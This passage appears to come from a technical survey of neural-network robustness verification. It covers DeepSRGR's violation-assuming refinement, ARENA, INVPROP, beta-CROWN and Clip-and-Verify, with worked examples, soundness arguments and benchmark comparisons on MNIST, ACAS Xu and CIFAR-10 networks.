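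Now suppose it is true at the start of a round, and let x′ be any input in the ball at which t wins. The values of all the neurons when the network runs on x′ satisfy the constraints of Y by assumption. They also satisfy y_c − y_t ≤ 0, because t wins, and y_c − y_s ≥ 0 for every excluded rival s, because s never wins. These values are therefore a feasible solution of every LP in the round. Since the new ranges run from the LPs' minima to their maxima, they contain x′ and its neuron values. If a neuron's new range has no negative values, the neuron is active at x′, so fixing it as active is correct there. DeepPoly's two lines are valid over the whole range from which it builds them, so the values at x′ also satisfy the constraints from the new run, and the new Y contains the violation.

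So no round can remove a real violation. If no point in Y satisfies the violation constraints, or if the margin is positive throughout Y, then no violating x′ exists.

The argument needs one change to DeepPoly. DeepPoly normally requires a neuron's numerical range to contain every value its linear bounds allow, but the ranges from the LPs can break this rule. Yang and colleagues therefore define Y as the set of points that satisfy both the linear bounds and the numerical ranges. A real violation satisfies both, so it lies in Y.

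The algorithm is sound if arithmetic is exact. Yang and colleagues ignored rounding errors in their version of DeepPoly because LP solving with guaranteed rounding was too slow for their experiments, so their program is not strictly sound.

### Why the region need not shrink steadily

One would expect narrower ranges always to give a smaller Y. They don't, because DeepPoly chooses each neuron's lower line by area and may change its choice when the range changes. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a single ReLU, y = ReLU(z):

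- For z in [−2, 3], the positive part of the range is longer, so DeepPoly takes y ≥ z. The upper line is y ≤ 0.6·z + 1.2.
- For z in [−2, 1], the negative part is longer, so it takes y ≥ 0. The upper line is y ≤ (z + 2)/3.

The point z = 1, y = 0 violates y ≥ z, so the encoding for the wide range excludes it, but the encoding for the narrow range allows it. If a later layer computes y − z, whose true minimum is 0, DeepPoly's lower bound is exact on the wide range but −1 on the narrow range.

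This rules out the standard convergence proof, which needs an operation that always turns smaller sets into smaller sets. Yang and colleagues prove a weaker theorem instead. DeepPoly has two possible lower lines for each uncertain neuron, so the network has only finitely many combinations of lower lines. If the loop ran forever, at least one combination would occur infinitely often. The ranges the LPs compute never widen, because each LP includes the previous ranges among its constraints. With the lower lines fixed, narrower ranges give tighter encodings, so the sets Y from all rounds with the same combination are nested.

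A lemma then shows that such a shrinking sequence converges to a set that DeepPoly can represent. The coefficients of the linear bounds stay within fixed limits, so some subsequence converges, and the limiting coefficients define the limiting set. The run can therefore approach only finitely many sets. If only one combination of lower lines occurs infinitely often, the run approaches only one set.

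The theorem doesn't say that the limit is empty when the region is spurious, or how many rounds it takes to get near the limit. In fact the loop can get stuck immediately. Take the two neurons from the illustration of kPoly, p = ReLU(x1 + x2) and q = ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs in [−1, 1], and suppose that the margin is

1.5 + x1 − p − q.

Since p + q equals x1 plus the larger of |x1| and |x2|, the true margin is 1.5 minus the larger of |x1| and |x2|, which is at least 0.5. The two upper lines add up to x1 + 2, so DeepPoly's lower bound on the margin is −0.5 and the encoding allows a violation at every input in the square. The LPs therefore return the ranges they started with, and every later round repeats the first. DeepSRGR would not prove this network robust in any number of rounds, although the network has only two uncertain neurons.

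Unlike here, the false alarm in the earlier example was confined to a corner. DeepSRGR makes progress when assuming a violation rules out part of a range, and each part it rules out can make the next round more effective. When the approximation error is spread evenly over the ball, assuming a violation doesn't narrow down where it could be.

### Three optimisations

In the LPs in step 5, Yang and colleagues use Planet's triangle relaxation for each uncertain neuron, which is tighter than DeepPoly's two lines. This also avoids the problem with changing slopes, at least within the LPs, because the triangle over a narrow range always lies inside the triangle over a wider one. The choice of relaxation makes no difference on the example network because only the upper line affects the new ranges.

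The 2020 preprint by Yang and colleagues also describes a smaller region to search. The verifier can require a tie, y_c − y_t = 0, instead of y_c − y_t ≤ 0. Suppose some input x′ in the ball is a violation. The ball is convex, so the straight line from the centre x to x′ stays inside it. The correct class beats every rival at x but not at x′, and the scores change continuously, so there must be a first point on the line where some rival ties with the correct class and no rival is ahead. If the verifier excludes ties for every rival on its list, it has therefore excluded all violations. The rival at the first tie may not be the one that wins at x′, so excluding ties for only one rival doesn't prove that this rival never wins.

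If the network is robust, the tie can't narrow the input ranges in the first round. When the encoding allows a negative margin for some input, it also contains the network's real output for that input, where the margin is positive. Because the encoding is convex, it contains every point between the two, including one with a margin of exactly zero, so the tie keeps this input. The tie can still narrow the ranges of neurons in deeper layers in the first round. Later encodings no longer have to contain the real outputs of a robust network, so from the second round on, the tie may narrow the input ranges too.

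The published version of the paper leaves out this optimisation and lists only the other two. Both versions print the same robustness results, but only the preprint states that those runs used the tie. The results therefore don't show how much the tie contributes.

DeepSRGR starts with the rival that has the smallest region. The exact size is hard to compute, so it uses the lower bound on the margin from the first DeepPoly run. A bound just below zero suggests a small region, so a rival with a bound of −0.1 comes before one with a bound of −2. Once DeepSRGR has excluded the first rival, it can add the inequality y_c − y_s ≥ 0 to the constraints for the second. This removes the points at which the encoding lets both rivals beat the correct class. The hardest rival comes last, when the most inequalities are available. But if it can't be excluded, the answer is "unknown" and the work on the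 others was wasted.

### Bounding the share of violating inputs

The new input ranges that DeepSRGR computes are useful even when the proof fails. They form a box that contains all violations by rival t, so the volume of the box is an upper bound on the volume of the violating inputs. On the example network, the box has an area of 1/3 after the first round of LPs, and the input square has an area of 4, so we can conclude without a second DeepPoly run that at most a twelfth of the inputs are violations.

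Yang and colleagues use this to verify quantitative robustness, which requires only that the network classify correctly on at least a stated fraction η of the ball. They add up the volumes of the boxes for all rival classes that the verifier could not exclude, and the property holds if the sum is at most a fraction 1 − η of the ball's volume. They use boxes because no known method quickly computes the exact volume of a general high-dimensional polytope, and random sampling would give only an estimate.

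Assuming a tie doesn't work here, because a box around the points where two classes have equal scores might not contain the inputs where the rival scores strictly higher.

### Joint constraints and several rivals at once

In the example where the loop gets stuck, the joint inequality that kPoly derives for the two neurons gives p + q ≤ 1 + x1. The margin is then at least 0.5, and the false alarm disappears. *ARENA* (Zhong, Ta and Khoo, 2023) combines such joint constraints with DeepSRGR's loop. It puts the uncertain neurons of each layer into groups of three, with one neuron shared between neighbouring groups, and adds PRIMA's inequalities for each group to the LPs.

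ARENA can also exclude several rivals at once. The condition that at least one of them wins can't be written as a set of linear inequalities, so ARENA computes the convex hull of the separate cases and gives that to the LP solver. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, the correct class has a score g between 0.8 and 4.8, and two rivals have scores r and s between 0 and 2. DeepPoly's lower bound on both margins is −0.2. If either rival wins, then g ≤ r + s, because neither r nor s is negative. This is one of the inequalities that describe the hull. With the hull as the assumed violation, a single round raises both lower bounds to 0.2, which excludes both rivals.

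Treating one rival at a time gives a better bound in the same example. For r alone, the second DeepPoly run gives 0.7. The hull is looser because it contains points where neither rival wins. One is g = 2, r = 1, s = 1, midway between a point where r ties with the correct class and a point where s does.

Computing the hull takes exponentially longer as the number of scores grows, so ARENA combines at most five rivals. Zhong and colleagues compared single rivals with batches of five on three MNIST networks. On a network of size 6×200, refinement proved 26 images robust with single rivals and 23 with batches, while the average time for a proved image fell from 4,810 to 1,297 seconds. Part of that drop in time may be because the three lost images were slow to prove. On 6×100, both versions proved 22 images, and the average time fell from 1,414 to 1,048 seconds.

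Unlike DeepSRGR, ARENA starts with the largest region. If ARENA cannot exclude the most difficult rival, it can stop at once. It combines rivals only after excluding one in at most two rounds, which suggests that the remaining, smaller regions will be easy.

Each LP solution also includes a specific input, and ARENA runs the network on that input to check whether it is a real violation. This can turn an "unknown" result into a proof that the network is not robust.

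The original DeepSRGR supported only fully connected networks. Zhong and colleagues rewrote it in C to handle convolutional networks too, and compared it with ARENA on networks with up to about 50,000 neurons. On average, ARENA gave a definite answer for 15.8% more images than DeepSRGR. The comparison somewhat favours ARENA because it counts the violations ARENA found, and DeepSRGR does not search for violations.

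### Deeper networks and Leaky ReLU

The idea of assuming a violation does not depend on ReLU. The lines bounding sigmoid and tanh neurons also get closer together when the neurons' ranges narrow, although these neurons have no active or inactive state to fix.

*Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) develops a closely related method for Leaky ReLU, the function max(αz, z), which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive constant α. The paper applies the method to Decima, a graph neural network that decides which computing task a cluster should run next. Written as an ordinary network, Decima has more than 100 layers and includes residual connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. Over that many layers, the errors of a single forward analysis can grow exponentially.

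Their method alternates between a forward pass with DeepPoly and a backward pass that starts from the assumed violation. The backward pass goes through the layers from last to first and solves two LPs per neuron, each containing only the layers from that neuron to the output. If the range a neuron would need for a violation does not overlap with its range from the forward pass, the proof is complete. In one of their small examples, a violation would require a hidden neuron to be at most −1.5, but the forward pass shows that it is always at least −0.1.

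These LPs are smaller than DeepSRGR's, but they lose the connection to the inputs. On the example network, an LP that starts at x3 would include the ranges x3 ∈ [−2, 2] and y2 ∈ [0.5, 4.5], but not the fact that both values depend on the same x1 and x2. Assuming a violation then gives 0.5 ≤ y2 ≤ y1 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1, which narrows x3 only to [−1, 2] and raises DeepPoly's bound on the margin from −0.5 to about −0.17. A second round narrows x3 to [−0.25, 2] and raises the bound to about 0.28, which completes the proof, while DeepSRGR needs only one round. In a network with over 100 layers, the smaller LPs could easily be worth the extra rounds.

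Wu and colleagues also combine rivals. Decima computes a vector for each waiting task and scores all the vectors with the same small network. The verifier can therefore build one set that contains the possible vectors of several rival tasks and check that none scores higher than the preferred task. If the check fails, the verifier removes the rival whose removal shrinks the set the most, handles it separately, and tries again with the rest.

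### The same ranges without an LP solver

The number of LPs limits how large a network any of these tools can handle. Kotha and colleagues, who credit Yang and colleagues with using the violation as a constraint, replaced the LPs with back-substitution in a method called INVPROP. For a violating input the margin m is zero or negative, so for any quantity v and any multiplier γ ≥ 0,

v ≤ v − γ·m.

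An upper bound on the right side over the whole ball is therefore also an upper bound on v at every violating input. The right side is linear in the neuron values, so back-substitution can bound it in the usual way.

On the example network, the first DeepPoly run gave m ≥ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5. With v = x1 and γ = 2,

x1 ≤ x1 − 2·(0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5) = −3·x2 − 3 ≤ 0,

since x2 is at least −1. This is the same upper bound on x1 that the LP gave. With γ = 2/3, the same calculation gives x2 ≤ −2/3, which also matches the LP. Setting γ = 0 gives the ordinary bound of 1 in both cases.

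The verifier has to find a good multiplier γ for each bound. INVPROP does this with gradient steps that also adjust the slopes of the lower lines. Any γ ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time. The computation runs on graphics processors.

INVPROP also needs repeated rounds. In an ordinary analysis, a neuron's range depends only on earlier layers, so one pass from input to output is enough. Assuming something about the output makes the range depend on later layers too, so tightening one neuron's range can help tighten the ranges in every other layer. In a control problem that Kotha and colleagues studied, repeated rounds reduced the total width of the ranges in one hidden layer by a factor of about 100. The computation needed to refine every layer grows with the square of the network's depth, so for large networks they apply the method only to layers near the output.

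They added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN and tested it on an object detector with 167,000 neurons, convolutions and five residual layers. A violation in this benchmark requires several output conditions to hold at the same time, so assuming a violation gives the verifier a strong constraint. Of the 116 problems that α,β-CROWN could not prove immediately, it proved 48 within five minutes, and 54 with INVPROP on the last two hidden layers. It was also faster with INVPROP on almost all of them.

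## DeepSRGR: what the experiments showed and what they cost

Yang and colleagues evaluated DeepSRGR on seven fully connected MNIST networks, from 6×20 (six hidden layers of 20 neurons) to 6×500, and on three 6×50 networks from ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system on which Katz and colleagues had tested Reluplex. The tool was written in Python, used the LP solver CBC, and ran up to 96 processes at once. It allowed at most five rounds of refinement for each rival label.

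For four of the MNIST networks, the DeepSRGR experiments used 50 randomly chosen images and a radius that was difficult for that network. The table shows how many images each tool proved robust and how long DeepSRGR took per image.

| Network | Radius | DeepPoly | DeepSRGR | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×100 | 0.037 | 14 | 35 | 781 s | 3,384 s |
| 6×100 | 0.026 | 19 | 31 | 1,689 s | 7,508 s |
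| 6×200 | 0.021 | 14 | 25 | 6,178 s | 23,157 s |
| 9×200 | 0.015 | 25 | 36 | 8,960 s | 61,760 s |

Refinement proved robustness for between 31% and 58% of the images on which DeepPoly had failed. On the 9×200 network, a DeepPoly run took at most 100 seconds, while a DeepSRGR run took two and a half hours on average and once took more than 17 hours. If that average includes the 25 images that DeepPoly proved robust alone, the other 25 took an average of about five hours each.

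We can't tell from these figures how many false alarms were left. Yang and colleagues neither searched for real violations nor ran a complete verifier, so some of the unproved images may actually be vulnerable.

### Smaller gains in larger networks

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues used binary search to find the largest radius at which each tool could prove robustness for the same three images on each of the seven networks. For one image on the 3×50 network, the radius rose from 0.049 with DeepPoly to 0.066 with DeepSRGR, a gain of 35%. On the 9×200 network, the largest increase was from 0.017 to 0.019.

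The next table averages the results over the three images. The last column gives the share of uncertain neurons that refinement fixed as active or inactive while excluding a rival.

| Network | Gain in radius | Uncertain neurons settled |
|---|---|---|
| 6×20 | 36% | 58% |
| 3×50 | 32% | 45% |
| 3×100 | 30% | 38% |
| 6×100 | 24% | 36% |
| 6×200 | 18% | 23% |
| 9×200 | 10% | 20% |
| 6×500 | 17% | 43% |

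The gain shrinks as networks get deeper or wider. With 100 neurons per layer, it falls from 30% for three layers to 24% for six, and with 200, it falls from 18% for six layers to 10% for nine. On the six-layer networks, it falls from 36% with 20 neurons per layer to 17% with 500. A likely reason is that DeepPoly's errors build up over more neurons, so its first encoding allows violations over more of the ball and assuming a violation rules out less. The exact percentages are uncertain because there are only three images per network and the radii have only three decimals. A reported rise from 0.010 to 0.011 could be anything from almost nothing to 21%.

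The share of uncertain neurons that refinement settles does not reliably predict the gain. For one rival on the 6×500 network, refinement settled 1,269 of 1,371 uncertain neurons, or 93%. Yet the average gain there was smaller than on the 3×100 network, where refinement settled a slightly smaller share. Neurons whose ranges barely cross zero are the easiest to settle, but they contribute the least error.

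### Counting the linear programs

Solving LPs takes up a large part of DeepSRGR's running time. For the first of the three images, the 3×100 network had 180 uncertain neurons, so the first round for each rival required 1,928 LPs, 1,568 of them for the pixels. DeepSRGR needed 19 rounds to exclude the image's six rivals, which required at most about 37,000 LPs. The true number is lower because later rounds skip neurons already settled.

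The same image on the 9×200 network had 987 uncertain neurons and nine rivals. Each first round took 3,542 LPs, and the 29 rounds together took up to about 103,000. That is 2.8 times as many as on the 3×100 network, but the average time in the first table is 11 times as long, so each LP probably took about four times as long on the deeper network, where it contains constraints for more layers and neurons. This estimate is rough because the times come from other images and radii.

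The number of inputs would be a bigger obstacle on colour images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so each round would need 6,144 LPs, plus those for the neurons. Parallel processing helps only within a round, because a round can't start until the previous one finishes.

Across the whole radius experiment, DeepSRGR excluded 128 rivals in an average of 2.875 rounds each, and about half of them in one or two.

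### Where refinement stalls

To see whether five rounds were too few, Yang and colleagues reran DeepSRGR with limits of 20 and 50 rounds on the 15 images it had failed to prove robust on the 3×100 network. DeepSRGR proved two of them robust with the 20-round limit and no others with the 50-round limit.

The extra rounds excluded 13 more rivals. Six of them took six rounds each, one took seven, two took eight, and the others took 13, 22, 27 and 32. But DeepSRGR starts with the rivals that look easiest, so it often excluded one and then failed to exclude a harder one. After 50 rounds, 13 images were still unproved, each because one rival had not been excluded.

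Refinement went very differently for the rivals it excluded and the ones it didn't. For the 13 it excluded, it settled an average of 102.8 neurons, 47% of them in the last round. Each settled neuron can help settle others, so progress tends to speed up shortly before the proof succeeds.

For the 13 rivals that remained, refinement settled only 8.5 neurons on average. After the ninth round at the latest, no neuron changed state and DeepPoly didn't switch any neuron's lower line. After that, only the numerical ranges could still shrink, and they evidently converged to values that still allowed a violation, so allowing even more rounds would probably have achieved little.

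Zhong and colleagues suggest that the triangle relaxation causes this stall, which is why ARENA adds joint constraints. ARENA also has an optional rule that ends the analysis when a round settles no new neuron. The rule fits what happened to the 13 remaining rivals, but it could also stop a slow proof that would eventually have succeeded.

Some of the 13 images may be impossible to prove robust because they have real violations. Zhong and colleagues ran the complete verifier α,β-CROWN on another 3×100 MNIST network, at the smaller radius of 0.028, and found violations for 13 of the first 100 test images. At radius 0.037, several of the 15 failures could easily have been vulnerable, and DeepSRGR's 35 proofs would then be closer to the best possible result than they appear.

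### Bounding the share of misclassified inputs

Earlier work sampled inputs near a given one to estimate how often the class changes, and treated a low rate as a sign that the given input is normal. DeepSRGR's remaining boxes give an upper bound on this rate that doesn't depend on sampling.

Yang and colleagues tested this on the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs. For five random input points on each of the three networks, they found the largest radius at which DeepPoly could prove full robustness, then increased it by 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 or 0.06. This gave 75 cases that DeepPoly could not prove outright. They split each region into 32 pieces and analysed each piece separately. DeepPoly's bound on the misclassified share of a region was the proportion of its pieces that DeepPoly could not prove robust.

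DeepSRGR's bound was at most half of DeepPoly's in more than 90% of the cases and less than a tenth in more than 75%.

Part of this advantage comes from how the two bounds count a failure. DeepPoly has to count a whole piece as misclassified when it can't prove it, so its smallest possible bound above zero is 1/32, or about 3%. DeepSRGR counts only the boxes left inside the piece. Suppose DeepPoly fails on four pieces, which gives a bound of 12.5%. If DeepSRGR proves two of them and leaves one box in each of the others, with every side half as long as the piece's, each box has 1/32 of its piece's volume. The bound is then

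2 × 1/32 × 1/32 ≈ 0.2%,

which is 64 times smaller. A fairer test would have let DeepPoly split the region further in the time that DeepSRGR spent on LPs.

The measure would also be much less informative for images. With 784 inputs, a box whose sides are each 1% shorter than the ball's has about 0.04% of the ball's volume, because 0.99^784 is about 0.0004. A verifier could guarantee that 99.96% of the ball is classified correctly even though it had ruled out almost none of any single pixel's range. Such a guarantee might be useful against random noise, but an attacker searches for violations, so they don't need to be common.

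### Rounding errors in the proofs

Yang and colleagues describe their method as the first to verify this kind of robustness for neural networks "with strict soundness guarantee". The algorithm gives that guarantee, but the program does not because it ignores rounding errors.

An LP solver stops when its solution is feasible and optimal to within a small tolerance, but DeepSRGR treats the result as exact. If the computed minimum for a pixel is slightly too high, the new box leaves out a thin slice of the region, which might contain a real violation. Later rounds start from the narrower ranges, so they exclude that slice too. The solver could also report that the constraints have no solution when a few points satisfy them.

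In principle a verifier can repair this by using the solver's weights on the constraints instead of its optimal value. With the multiplier 2, INVPROP's calculation on the example network gave x1 ≤ 0 for every violating input. Suppose rounding errors turn this multiplier into 1.999. Then

x1 ≤ x1 − 1.999·(0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5)
= 0.0005·x1 − 2.9985·x2 − 2.9985
≤ 0.0005.

This bound is a little looser but still valid. The verifier only has to round each step of this short calculation in the safe direction, as the original DeepPoly does with its coefficients.

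Rounding errors this small rarely change an answer. The proof for the example network ended with a margin of 0.25, far larger than any rounding error. The radius experiment is more sensitive to them because binary search ends at a radius where the proof barely succeeds, but an error there would probably affect only decimal places that the paper doesn't print.

### Comparisons with other verifiers

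DeepPoly is the only baseline in both the preprint and the published paper, so it is hard to tell how much DeepSRGR gains from assuming a violation. DeepSRGR also uses an LP solver and the triangle relaxation, which had already beaten DeepPoly in tests by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues. A fairer baseline would have been an LP verifier that tightens the same ranges without assuming a violation.

Results from other papers can't fill this gap. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also tested a 6×100 MNIST network at radius 0.026, but DeepPoly proved 16% of the images robust in their tests and 38% in the DeepSRGR paper. Either the networks or the images must have differed in difficulty.

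Some later papers discuss DeepSRGR without running it. For example, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) list it in *Abstraction and Refinement* among the incomplete methods that tighten bounds, but they don't include it when they compare their tool with other verifiers.

Zhong and colleagues compared ARENA with both DeepSRGR and PRIMA. ARENA's lead in definite answers was 15.8% over DeepSRGR and 16.6% over PRIMA. Both figures appear to be average differences in percentage points, which would put DeepSRGR and PRIMA within one point of each other. If so, DeepSRGR's method of assuming a violation produced about as many definite answers on these networks as PRIMA's joint constraints.

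However, DeepSRGR needed much more time. Zhong and colleagues report that ARENA took about as long as DeepSRGR or less. On the 9×200 network, ARENA averaged 3,858 seconds per image, compared with 239 for PRIMA. PRIMA might have done better with other settings, since Zhong and colleagues used the same configuration throughout, one originally chosen for a convolutional network.

The comparison with the complete verifier α,β-CROWN includes ARENA but not DeepSRGR. ARENA gave more definite answers than DeepSRGR on every network, and DeepSRGR's only definite answers are proofs, so ARENA's total of proofs and violations is a strict upper bound on the number of DeepSRGR's proofs. The table uses the November 2022 version of α,β-CROWN and the first 100 MNIST test images.

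| Network | Radius | DeepSRGR proved fewer than | ARENA proved | α,β-CROWN proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×100 | 0.028 | 68 | 63 (88 s) | 81 (41 s) |
| 6×100 | 0.025 | 51 | 45 (650 s) | 82 (182 s) |
| 6×200 | 0.016 | 51 | 48 (1,514 s) | 87 (313 s) |
| 9×200 | 0.015 | 49 | 43 (3,858 s) | 79 (456 s) |

On the last three networks, α,β-CROWN proved at least 30 more images robust than DeepSRGR could have. Some of the extra proofs come from encoding ReLUs exactly with MILP on those networks. Some of its speed comes from running on a graphics processor, while the other tools used ordinary processors.

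ARENA verified more images than the August 2022 version of α,β-CROWN on all five networks tested, including 63 against 54 on 3×100. In the January 2023 abstract presenting ARENA, Zhong and colleagues still claimed that it verifies more images than α,β-CROWN. Against the November version, this was true on only one of eleven networks, a 6×500 network for CIFAR-10, where ARENA verified 31 images and α,β-CROWN verified 21.

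## Clip-and-Verify: tightening bounds from linear constraints without an LP solver

On three of the four MNIST networks in the last comparison, α,β-CROWN proved at least 30 more images robust than DeepSRGR could have. Its basic method is branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases when the bounds are too loose to settle it, then bounds each case separately. In December 2025 its developers presented an addition, Clip-and-Verify, which tightens the bounds within each case. Like DeepSRGR, Clip-and-Verify uses linear constraints that any violation must satisfy, but it doesn't need an LP solver.

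### Splitting a problem into cases

On the example network, branch and bound splits on the sign of x3. Both cases are then linear, so back-substitution makes no relaxation error and finds a lower bound of 0.5 in each case, which matches the calculation by hand. Planet can make the same split, but it solves an LP for each case.

Splitting also works on the problem where DeepSRGR stopped making progress, with p = ReLU(x1 + x2), q = ReLU(x1 − x2) and margin 1.5 + x1 − p − q. Splitting only on the sign of x1 + x2 leaves the bound at −0.5 in both cases. Splitting again on the sign of x1 − x2 gives four cases, with margins 1.5 − x1, 1.5 − x2, 1.5 + x2 and 1.5 + x1, all of which are at least 0.5.

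The verifier stops splitting a case as soon as its lower bound is positive, so the running time depends heavily on how tight the bounds are and which neuron the verifier splits next. One common rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound. A later rule, filtered smart branching, computes the bounds for BaBSR's best few candidates and picks the best one. A verifier can also halve the range of an input instead of splitting a neuron, which suits networks with few inputs, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks.

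### β-CROWN: split constraints as multipliers

A split does more than fix a neuron's state. It also restricts the inputs, and ordinary back-substitution ignores this restriction because its last step minimises over the whole ball. Suppose the margin were

2·ReLU(x3) − x3 + 0.5,

which equals |x3| + 0.5 and is therefore at least 0.5. In the active case it becomes x3 + 0.5. Over the whole square, this can be as low as −1.5, although only inputs with x3 ≥ 0 belong to the case. The verifier has no uncertain neuron left to split, so it would be stuck.

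An LP solver can simply take x3 ≥ 0 as another constraint. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Beta-CROWN* (2021), found a way to include it in back-substitution. They subtract β·x3 from the expression, where β is any number that isn't negative. For inputs in the active case this can only lower the expression, so the minimum of

(1 − β)·x3 + 0.5

over the whole square is still a valid lower bound for the case. With β = 1 the bound is 0.5, which completes the proof. For an inactive neuron the verifier adds β·x3 instead.

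In a deeper network, the verifier makes this adjustment when back-substitution reaches the split neuron's layer, then continues towards the inputs. Every split neuron has its own multiplier. The verifier improves the multipliers and the slopes of the lower lines together by gradient steps, and it processes many cases at once on a graphics processor. It can stop at any time because every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. Wang and colleagues proved that the best choice gives the same bound an LP solver would get from the triangle relaxation with the same splits and neuron ranges.

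The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect cases that contain no inputs. If one split requires x1 ≤ 0 and another requires x1 ≥ 0.5, the verifier can add β·x1 and β·(0.5 − x1) to the margin. These terms sum to 0.5·β, so the bound grows without limit as β increases. Plain CROWN can't detect such contradictions, so a branch-and-bound verifier that uses it still needs an LP solver to be complete.

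Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. The table gives the average time, the average number of branches and the share of properties that timed out. The methods in the first two columns use the same splitting rule, BaBSR.

| Network | LP solver, BaBSR | β-CROWN, BaBSR | β-CROWN, filtered smart branching |
|---|---|---|---|
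| Base | 2,368 s, 1,021 branches, 36% | 226 s, 509,609 branches, 6% | 118 s, 208,018 branches, 3% |
| Wide | 2,871 s, 813 branches, 49% | 118 s, 217,691 branches, 3% | 78 s, 116,913 branches, 2% |
| Deep | 2,751 s, 401 branches, 39% | 6.1 s, 205 branches, 0% | 5.7 s, 41 branches, 0% |

On the Base network, β-CROWN processed about 5,000 times as many branches per second as the LP-based verifier. This figure is approximate because the LP results come from an earlier publication and different hardware. A comparison with the verifier from *Fast and Complete* tests the multipliers better, because that verifier runs CROWN on a graphics processor without them. It averaged 695 seconds on the Base network and timed out on 17% of the properties.

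Splitting also did better than the more elaborate relaxations. On the small convolutional MNIST network, OptC2V proved 43.6% of 1,000 images robust and PRIMA proved 59.8%. β-CROWN proved 72.7% in an average of seven seconds, and attacks show that no verifier could prove more than 73.2%. The convex relaxation barrier still applies to each case that β-CROWN bounds, but it matters less because the verifier can examine so many cases.

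β-CROWN's gradient steps can in principle also tighten the ranges of hidden neurons after a split, but this takes a lot of computation because there are far more hidden neurons than outputs. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), existing implementations therefore compute the ranges once, at the start, and keep them for the whole search. A case 20 splits deep may cover a tiny part of the ball but still use lines computed to hold over the whole ball.

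### Constraints that the search has already computed

Clip-and-Verify tightens the ranges using linear inequalities in the network's inputs. A verifier based on back-substitution already produces many of these inequalities, but normally discards them after taking their minimum.

One source is the final bound on the margin. On the example network, back-substitution gave

margin ≥ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5.

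The minimum of the right side is −0.5, so the proof fails. But the inequality does prove that the margin is positive wherever the right side is positive, which is 23/24 of the square. Only inputs that satisfy

0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5 ≤ 0

remain to be checked. Clip-and-Verify uses this kind of constraint when the search splits input ranges. If there are several rivals, each inequality applies only to the search for a violation by its own rival, since an input at which a 3 wins may not be one at which an 8 does.

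When the search splits neurons, each split supplies a linear constraint on the inputs. Requiring z ≥ 0 for a neuron in a deep layer isn't itself a linear condition on the inputs, but back-substitution has already found a linear upper bound on z in terms of the inputs, and that bound must be at least 0 wherever z ≥ 0. Similarly, the linear lower bound must be at most 0 wherever z ≤ 0. The verifier stores these bounds at the start and looks them up after each split, so a case 20 splits deep has 20 constraints available.

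### Relaxed clipping: a smaller input box

Relaxed clipping uses a constraint to shrink the box of inputs. Take a constraint a·x + c ≤ 0 and an input x_i whose coefficient a_i is positive. The other inputs leave the most room for x_i when each of them makes its own term as small as possible, so

x_i ≤ (−c − Σ over j ≠ i of the smallest value of a_j·x_j) / a_i.

If a_i is negative, the same calculation gives a lower bound on x_i. On the example network, where both inputs can be as low as −1, the constraint gives

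0.5·x1 ≤ −1.5 − 1.5·(−1) = 0, so x1 ≤ 0,
1.5·x2 ≤ −1.5 − 0.5·(−1) = −1, so x2 ≤ −2/3.

The new box is [−1, 0] × [−1, −2/3], the same box that DeepSRGR found by solving LPs. Running back-substitution again on this box completes the proof, as it did with DeepSRGR.

For one constraint, this is the smallest box that contains all the remaining inputs, and the computation grows linearly with the number of input variables. For several constraints, the verifier computes a box for each one in parallel and keeps the tightest limits.

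The verifier can then update the range of every neuron by evaluating the stored linear bounds on the smaller box, without repeating back-substitution. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, where this takes 0.3 seconds per case and recomputing the bounds takes 10 seconds.

Clipping is more effective after a split than before it. Suppose the verifier halves the range of x1 on the example network. The constraint still applies in both halves, and in the right half, where x1 ≥ 0, only the point (0, −1) satisfies it. If no point in a half satisfies the constraint, the computed lower limit of some input exceeds its upper limit, and the verifier can discard that half immediately. This happens when the verifier halves the range of x2 instead, because no point with x2 ≥ 0 satisfies the constraint.

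### Complete clipping: tighter neuron bounds

A box only approximates the set of remaining inputs. In the example, they form a triangle that fills half of the new box. Complete clipping instead keeps the constraint and uses it directly to bound individual neurons.

To bound x3 from below, it adds β times the left side of the constraint, with β ≥ 0. The left side is zero or negative at every remaining input, so

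x3 ≥ x3 + β·(0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5)
= (1 + 0.5·β)·x1 + (1.5·β − 1)·x2 + 1.5·β.

The minimum of the last line over the original square is −2 + 2.5·β for β below 2/3 and −0.5·β above it, because the coefficient of x2 changes sign at β = 2/3. The best choice is therefore β = 2/3, which gives x3 ≥ −1/3. A similar calculation with β = 2 gives x3 ≤ 1.

The bound is a piecewise linear function of β, with breakpoints where an input's coefficient changes sign. If the constraint helps, the bound rises at first and later falls. The verifier only has to sort the breakpoints and find the one where the slope stops being positive, which takes time proportional to n·log n for n inputs. This gives the same optimum as an LP solver. INVPROP uses the same inequality but searches for its multipliers by gradient steps.

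Complete clipping can settle neurons that relaxed clipping cannot. For example, the extra neuron from the DeepSRGR example has input x1 + 3·x2 + 2.5. The new box alone leaves its state uncertain, but doubling the constraint gives x1 + 3·x2 ≤ −3, so the neuron's input is at most −0.5 and it is inactive at every remaining point.

When there are several constraints, each has its own multiplier. Complete clipping starts with all the multipliers at zero and goes through them one at a time, finding the best value of each while holding the others fixed, a procedure called coordinate ascent. It may stop short of the true optimum, because sometimes the bound improves only if two multipliers change together. The result also depends on the order, so Zhou and colleagues start with the constraints whose boundaries lie closest to the centre of the box. In one large search, this ordering improved only about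 4% of the bounds, usually by very little.

They illustrate the effect of a neuron split with

z1 = x1 − 7·x2 + 6, z2 = 5·x1 − x2 − 7,

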